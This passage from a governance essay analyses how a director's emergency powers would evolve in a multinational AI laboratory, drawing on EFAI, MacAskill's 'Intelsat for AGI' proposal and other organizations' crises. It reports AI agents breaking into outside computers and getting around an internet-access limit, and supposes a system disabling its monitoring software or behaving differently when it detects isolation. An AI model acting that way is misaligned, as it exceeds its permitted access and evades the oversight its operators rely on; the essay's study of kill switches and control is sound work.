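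- whether the head gained any discretion, and whether member states granted it or the head seized it
- whether the head was acting on the staff's own judgement or on the wishes of powerful states
- whether the discretion had an expiry date or other limits
- what the rules allowed, what the head did, and how much unearmarked money and how many staff he or she had, on the day before the crisis and again one, three, five and ten years later

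The dataset would also need organizations that the crisis barely affected, because secretariats' powers have tended to grow even without crises. Suppose that on a ten-point scale of discretion, organizations affected by a crisis rise from 3 to 5 over five years, while similar unaffected organizations rise from 3 to 4. Then only one of the two points is plausibly due to the crisis. A global shock like COVID-19 leaves few organizations unaffected, so researchers would have to compare badly affected organizations with slightly affected ones.

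The dataset would not have to be large. If the 75 organizations in Debre and Dijkstra's sample each went through three crises, it would have 225 entries. If a quarter of these involved some expansion, as in 2020, researchers could check whether the expansion lasted in about 56 cases. The margin of error for the share that lasted would be about 13 percentage points either way, which is small enough to tell a strong ratchet from a weak one.

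Some of the measures needed to compare many organizations already exist, such as the yearly scores of written powers by Hooghe, Marks and colleagues and the work of Heldt and Schmidtke on money and staff. For national governments, Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, has coded the formal rules on emergencies in all democracies from 1800 to 2012, which shows that written emergency powers can be coded on a large scale. *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* (2024) proposes measuring how long an organization takes to recognize a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out, and tries this on the 2014 Ebola outbreak. These timings could help estimate how much time pressure officials feel, which Olsson and Verbeek (2016), in *International organisations and crisis management*, link to an organization's autonomy in a crisis as one factor among others.

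Practice would be the hardest part to code. Coders would have to establish, for dozens of organizations, whether the head consulted the members before acting, and minutes often don't record a telephone call to an ambassador. Many entries would also stay blank until another crisis came. Kortendiek notes that existing research concentrates on decisions by elites. Coders who read only resolutions and budgets would share that bias, and would have missed the new asylum interviews on Chios.

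## What the record predicts for the management of a multinational AI laboratory

The record does not yet include a multinational AI laboratory. Seven European governments launched one in December 2026, but it has not begun work, and more ambitious projects are still only proposals. The director of such a laboratory might have to stop an experiment or release a system before the owners could meet. Past crises at health agencies, lenders and peacekeeping missions offer some guidance on what would happen afterwards to the director's freedom to act without the owners, but applying them to AI requires inference.

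### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) together with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release, describes a non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for private investors and needs too much computing power for universities. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD and the German technology firm Schwarz Digits, have initially committed 800 million euros over five years. The governments plan to add 100 million hours of processor time a year, or about 11,400 graphics processors running day and night.

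The states are preparing a consortium under EU law to pool their computing capacity. According to Libnanews, a Lebanese news site, this consortium will own the laboratory, a non-profit European company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. If the founders keep to this plan, the laboratory's management will have a good deal of autonomy in ordinary times.

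Nobody directs the laboratory yet. An advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help choose the leadership, the first lines of research and the rules for sharing public computing time. Operations should start in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*, a Polish press report. Neither report mentions emergency rules. The founders may not have written any, since neither the consortium nor the company exists yet.

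It is also unclear who will control the laboratory's resources. Libnanews reports that the private contributions combine money, computing time and help from engineers, and that the founders have not said how much cash the laboratory will receive. They also have not said which countries will supply the processor hours. If one country supplied a third of them, its government could slow the laboratory considerably by giving those machines to other users.

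EFAI may have fewer emergencies than the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It plans to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientific research, and it intends to practise open science. If a member copied results the laboratory was about to publish, that would hardly be theft. But the founders haven't decided how to license its models, so some of its work could still be worth stealing.

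### A proposal to copy Intelsat

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a much more ambitious project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Under his plan, a group of mostly democratic countries would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization that the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a global satellite system. He describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

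The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes.

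The three kinds of urgent decision a director might face would come under different rules. Deploying a system is on MacAskill's list of major decisions. Cutting off a member suspected of theft probably is too, since the list includes enforcing the project's agreements. But stopping a training run isn't on the list, so it would seem to need only a simple majority. The United States could stop a run by itself or restart one that somebody else had stopped.

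To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent of the votes. That is nearly all the votes the other founders hold, though countries that joined later could also supply them. In MacAskill's summary, two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, so any four of the nine could block a deployment. The treaty text in his appendix omits this condition, so the United States could overrule all eight other founders if later members had bought enough votes and sided with it.

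The plan has no executive head and no faster procedure for emergencies. A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and one or more private companies would develop the AI under contract. So the first people to notice a danger would be a contractor's engineers, and the first person able to act on it would probably be a company executive. The members would also adopt a "responsible scaling policy" by a two-thirds vote. The plan does not specify the policy's contents, but the members could use it to decide who may stop a training run and for how long.

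Instead, MacAskill relies on physical controls. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and divide them among the founders. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. He intends these measures to stop the United States from taking over the project, but they would also be useful in an emergency. If each founder could use the switches alone, which the plan doesn't specify, stopping a system would be far easier than deploying one.

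Intelsat had a rule for breaking deadlocks. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes but needed another 12.5 per cent for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it for ever. Sixty days would be far too long to wait if a training run had gone wrong, but a laboratory's founding treaty could set the limit at 60 hours.

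Intelsat's history also shows a dominant member giving up control. The 1964 agreements were temporary, and under them an American company, COMSAT, managed the satellite system. In exchange for a quick deal on favourable terms, the United States had promised to negotiate permanent agreements later. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. The case doesn't involve emergency discretion, and the United States had expected to lose influence. But it suggests that members can take power back more easily if the first agreement obliges everyone to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty would require permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

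Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organization, have drafted a treaty that would create an Executive Council and a Director-General. The treaty is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so the Director-General would be more like a chief inspector than the head of a laboratory.

### The training pauses of 2026

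Two American companies made urgent decisions about AI training in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, and is unrelated to the agents of principal-agent theory.) The attack ended on 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company didn't discover until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. By then the victim had already made the attack public.

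In August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached outside systems during tests, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and had also paused its riskier training for several weeks.

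OpenAI intervened again on 20 September, stopping a training run in which an agent had got around a limit on its internet access. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in any use of them with outside tools. The Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in the summer.

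Stopping one misbehaving system was probably an easy decision, but pausing everything else was harder because it cost much more and the company couldn't be sure how widespread the problem was. In both companies, the management that ordered a pause could also decide when to end it. In a multinational laboratory, the members might argue for weeks about who may restart a run, even if they readily forgave the director for stopping it at midnight.

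The July incident also complicates the usual assumption that staff know more than the governments that supervise them. OpenAI's engineers understood their systems better than anyone else, but the victim knew about the attack before the engineers knew they had caused it. A laboratory's member governments may likewise learn of an emergency from a hospital or an intelligence service before the director does.

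### Which lessons carry over

The cases from other organizations suggest seven factors that affect how much discretion an executive head keeps, though these factors would work somewhat differently in a laboratory.

| Factor | In a multinational AI laboratory | Likely effect after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Extreme for a few hours or days | Members lose their main reason for tolerating bold action |
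| Staff expertise and information | Governments struggle to check technical claims | The director keeps an advantage |
| A dominant member | It may host the computers as well as having the most votes | The director's freedom depends on its support |
| Whose rights are affected | A halt delays everyone, a suspension harms one member, a deployment can harm outsiders | Resistance is strongest where an identifiable victim can complain |
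| Visible success | Staff can examine a system they have stopped, but may find nothing conclusive | False alarms weaken the director |
| Voting thresholds | Changing the rules takes a large majority | Written powers last, and unwritten ones are hard to add |
| Control of money | Members supply computers as well as cash | A few members can punish the director without a vote |

A cautious director may find it easier than the WHO did to show that an intervention worked. A laboratory can restart a training run on isolated computers and watch whether the dangerous behaviour returns, whereas nobody can rerun an epidemic to find out how many people would have died without a travel warning. The test might fail, for example if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is isolated, but the members would still have more evidence than health ministers usually do.

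The dominant member matters most when the other factors conflict. At the IMF, the largest shareholders got several exceptional loans approved that the staff might not have made on their own. A laboratory director who stops a training run after a call from the largest member's government has not gained much autonomy, even if the minutes record the decision as the director's.

### Three decisions by an invented director

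Suppose nine states own a Joint AI Laboratory. The largest has 40 per cent of the votes, pays 40 per cent of the budget and hosts half the computers. Ordinary decisions need a majority of the votes and rule changes need two-thirds, so the largest member can block a rule change alone. The director manages the research but, except in an emergency, needs the board's approval to stop a major training run, suspend a member's access or deploy a system outside the laboratory.

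The percentages below are rough judgements about what one would find five years later, using the four results from the first section. They are inferences from the record of other organizations, not the output of a statistical model.

| Director's decision | Lapse | Codification | Codification with new checks | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts a training run | 20% | 5% | 60% | 15% |
| Suspends a small member's access | 20% | 5% | 50% | 25% |
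| Suspends the largest member's access | 20% | 5% | 15% | 60% |
| Deploys a system early | 10% | 5% | 30% | 55% |

### Halting a training run

One night, engineers notice that a system in training has begun to disable the software that monitors it. The director stops the run and tells the board in the morning. The system stays off for two weeks while the staff examine it.

The members will probably write the director's power to stop runs into the rules, with some conditions, because engineers will be just as unable to wait for instructions from nine governments next time. For example, the director might be able to stop any run at once but have to report within a day and get the board's approval to keep it stopped for more than two weeks. The WHO's Director-General obtained written emergency powers on similar terms after SARS.

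A halt would also lose fairly little computing time, and the board can reverse it. If EFAI stopped all its publicly funded computing for two weeks, it would lose about 3.8 million of the 100 million processor hours planned for the year. It could recover some of that by lending the machines to universities during the halt. No member would suffer much more than the rest, so no government would have a special reason to punish the director as a warning to others.

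But members might react differently if the laboratory were in a close race. MacAskill wants his project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI partly so that it could slow down, and he thinks that even a few months' pause could be hugely valuable. A laboratory with a rival one month behind couldn't pause that long without losing its lead. If the director stopped a run and the engineers then found nothing wrong with the system, some members would say that the director had given away half the lead for no reason. They might refuse to codify the power to stop runs, and the next director might hesitate to use it. The WHO's slow response to Ebola in 2014, five years after its much-criticized response to swine flu, shows that such hesitation can occur even when the written power survives.

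The details of a codified power would matter a great deal. If a halt ends after two weeks unless a majority of the board votes to extend it, an even split lets the run restart. If a halt continues until a majority votes to end it, an even split keeps the system off. The director's power to stop a run would look almost the same on paper under both rules, but the second would give the director a much stronger position in any argument with the largest member.

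### Suspending a member after suspected theft

Suppose the laboratory's security staff see very large downloads from the accounts of one member country's researchers and suspect that somebody is copying a model's weights. That afternoon the director suspends access for everyone from that country.

If the member has 3 per cent of the votes and hosts no computers, the members will most likely codify the power to suspend access and add new checks, though this prediction is less certain than the one for a halt. The other members don't want anyone to steal their work, so they have a reason to keep a fast way of suspending access. They also know they could be the next to face a mistaken accusation, so they will want safeguards, such as a limit of a few days on any suspension, a right to see the evidence and a vote in which the accused member takes no part. The Security Council eventually added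 a review procedure to its blacklist for similar reasons. Unlike the people on that list, a small member state could demand such a procedure from its seat on the board without first having to win in court.

But the members may find it hard to agree on a text that writes the power down. The accused government will insist it was innocent, and the best evidence may come from another member's spies, who won't want to share it. If more than a third of the votes were against the text, the rules would stay as they were. The power could then lapse because no later director wanted to repeat the quarrel.

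Suspending the largest member would be much riskier for the director. Without needing a vote, that member could stop paying or refuse to let the laboratory use the half of its computers on the member's territory. The Soviet Union and France limited UN peacekeeping after Dag Hammarskjöld's Congo operation by refusing to pay. If the laboratory lost half its computers, it would probably restore the member's access quickly, and the next director would be unlikely to try another suspension.

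The other eight members might defend the director, though, because a director who can act against the largest member is useful to them. They hold 60 per cent of the votes, more than enough to block any rule that formally restricted the power. The encryption scheme in MacAskill's plan would strengthen their position further. The largest member could seize the computers on its own territory, but it couldn't run the protected models without parts of the weights that other founders hold. If the scheme worked, each side would have something the other needed, and they might agree on a written power with strict safeguards.

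The director's reason for acting would also matter, because governments may know more about theft than the laboratory's staff do. A director who suspends a small member because the largest member's intelligence service says so is carrying out that government's policy. Five years later, the written power to suspend members might look like an increase in the director's autonomy, even though the largest member decided when to use it.

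### Deploying a system early

In the third case, a cyberattack is shutting down hospitals and power stations in several member states. The laboratory has a system that can find and repair the weaknesses the attackers are using, but the staff need six more weeks to test it. The director gives it to the members' security agencies that evening.

The members will probably take this decision away from the director afterwards, whether or not the system works. If it fails, perhaps by damaging the networks it was meant to protect, people outside the laboratory will suffer and will blame the director. If it works, governments will realize that the laboratory has something of great military value and will want to control it themselves. They could require approval from a committee of three or four governments that is available at any hour. The laboratory would then have more authority, because it could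 deploy systems in emergencies, but its director would have less autonomy.

MacAskill wants the member governments to decide on deployment by a two-thirds vote so that no single country controls the resulting systems. Those governments would have even less reason to leave the decision to one official.

The European Central Bank's experience suggests a different outcome, since the bank kept its disputed power to buy bonds after its measures seemed to work. If the laboratory's system had visibly saved lives, perhaps no government would want to be the one to propose punishing the director. Members who benefited could let the director do the same thing in the next attack, and this would become established practice without a vote. However, the central bank doesn't have to ask governments for a budget every year, and the European treaties protect its independence. A laboratory director who depends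 on members for money and computers would find it harder to turn one success into a lasting power.

The members might also take a middle course and let the director release defensive tools that the board has approved in advance, such as software that repairs security flaws but can't attack other computers. This would codify the director's power to act but add new checks on it. The result would resemble UN peacekeeping, which continued after the Secretary-General lost much of the freedom to direct it.

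### Where the analogy is weakest

Unlike most secretariats, an AI laboratory has a capability of its own. The WHO's Director-General can recommend that travellers stay away from a city, but governments control the airports. A laboratory's staff could have a system on their computers that can write software, answer questions about weapons or break into networks. The IMF's Board could end the systemic exemption by repealing it, because the exemption was only a rule. But if a laboratory's members withdrew the director's right to deploy a system, the staff would still be able to deploy it until somebody changed the passwords or moved the machines.

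The IMF is a closer parallel to an AI laboratory than the WHO is, because it holds money that it could lend unwisely. But the IMF pays out its loans in instalments, so it can stop a loan partway through. Once a laboratory has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a later vote cannot undo that.

This makes the five-year comparison less informative. Suppose the director publishes a system's weights during a crisis, and the members respond by banning any further release without their unanimous consent. Five years later, a researcher would correctly record a rollback, even though people around the world were still running the system. For decisions like this, who can act in the first hour may matter more than who holds the power five years later.

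An irreversible act could also change who can undo the director's new powers. Posner and Vermeule's objection to the ratchet assumes that the same parties can bargain again on the same terms after the crisis. They may be unable to if one member has used an advanced AI system during it to gain a large economic or military lead. The United States accepted a smaller role in Intelsat partly because it still wanted its allies' cooperation. A country that controlled the most powerful AI systems might not need its partners enough to keep a promise to renegotiate, so MacAskill's five-year deadline could come too late.

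Physical control of the computers, however, could make rollback quicker and easier than the record of other organizations suggests. Member states that disliked what the WHO did had to wait for the next budget or the next Assembly, but a government that hosts an AI laboratory's data centre can cut off the electricity the same day. EFAI plans to run on computing time from public infrastructure, so its members may have this control even if the statutes never mention emergencies.

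But a switch is useful only if its holder knows there is a reason to press it, and in July 2026 OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover its own part in it. A switch also has no effect on copies of the system running elsewhere. A government quarrelling with the other members about money could misuse its switch by threatening to shut the laboratory down, and a host government could expel the staff and keep the machines. MacAskill wants the other founders to have the switches and hold parts of the weights because half the computers in his plan would be in the United States.

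Emergencies in AI may also follow one another too quickly for members to review each one and write new rules before the next. Little more than two months passed between the July attack and OpenAI's second round of pauses, while the WHO's member states took two years to finish revising the International Health Regulations after SARS. If a laboratory had several emergencies while its members were still negotiating, the director's habits would become established practice before anyone had written a rule. A temporary power might never lapse because each new emergency would be a reason to renew it. Researchers studying such a laboratory should therefore compare its director's autonomy after six months and one year, as well as after five years.

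Private contractors further weaken the analogy. WHO and IMF officials work for organizations that belong to their members, whereas under MacAskill's plan the people closest to the system would work for a company with its own shareholders and perhaps other customers. The company might stop a training run to protect its reputation, or keep one going to meet a deadline. Its managers could also resist losing the contract by pointing out that nobody else understood the system. COMSAT managed Intelsat's satellites for about fifteen years before the members finished replacing it, and satellites are much easier for a new manager to understand than a half-trained AI system.

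EFAI's founders could settle some of these questions before the laboratory opens. They have yet to create the consortium and the company, so they can still write into the statutes who may stop a training run, how soon the board must meet and whose votes are needed to restart it. Such rules are easiest to agree on now, because no government knows whether it will be the one that wants a run stopped.
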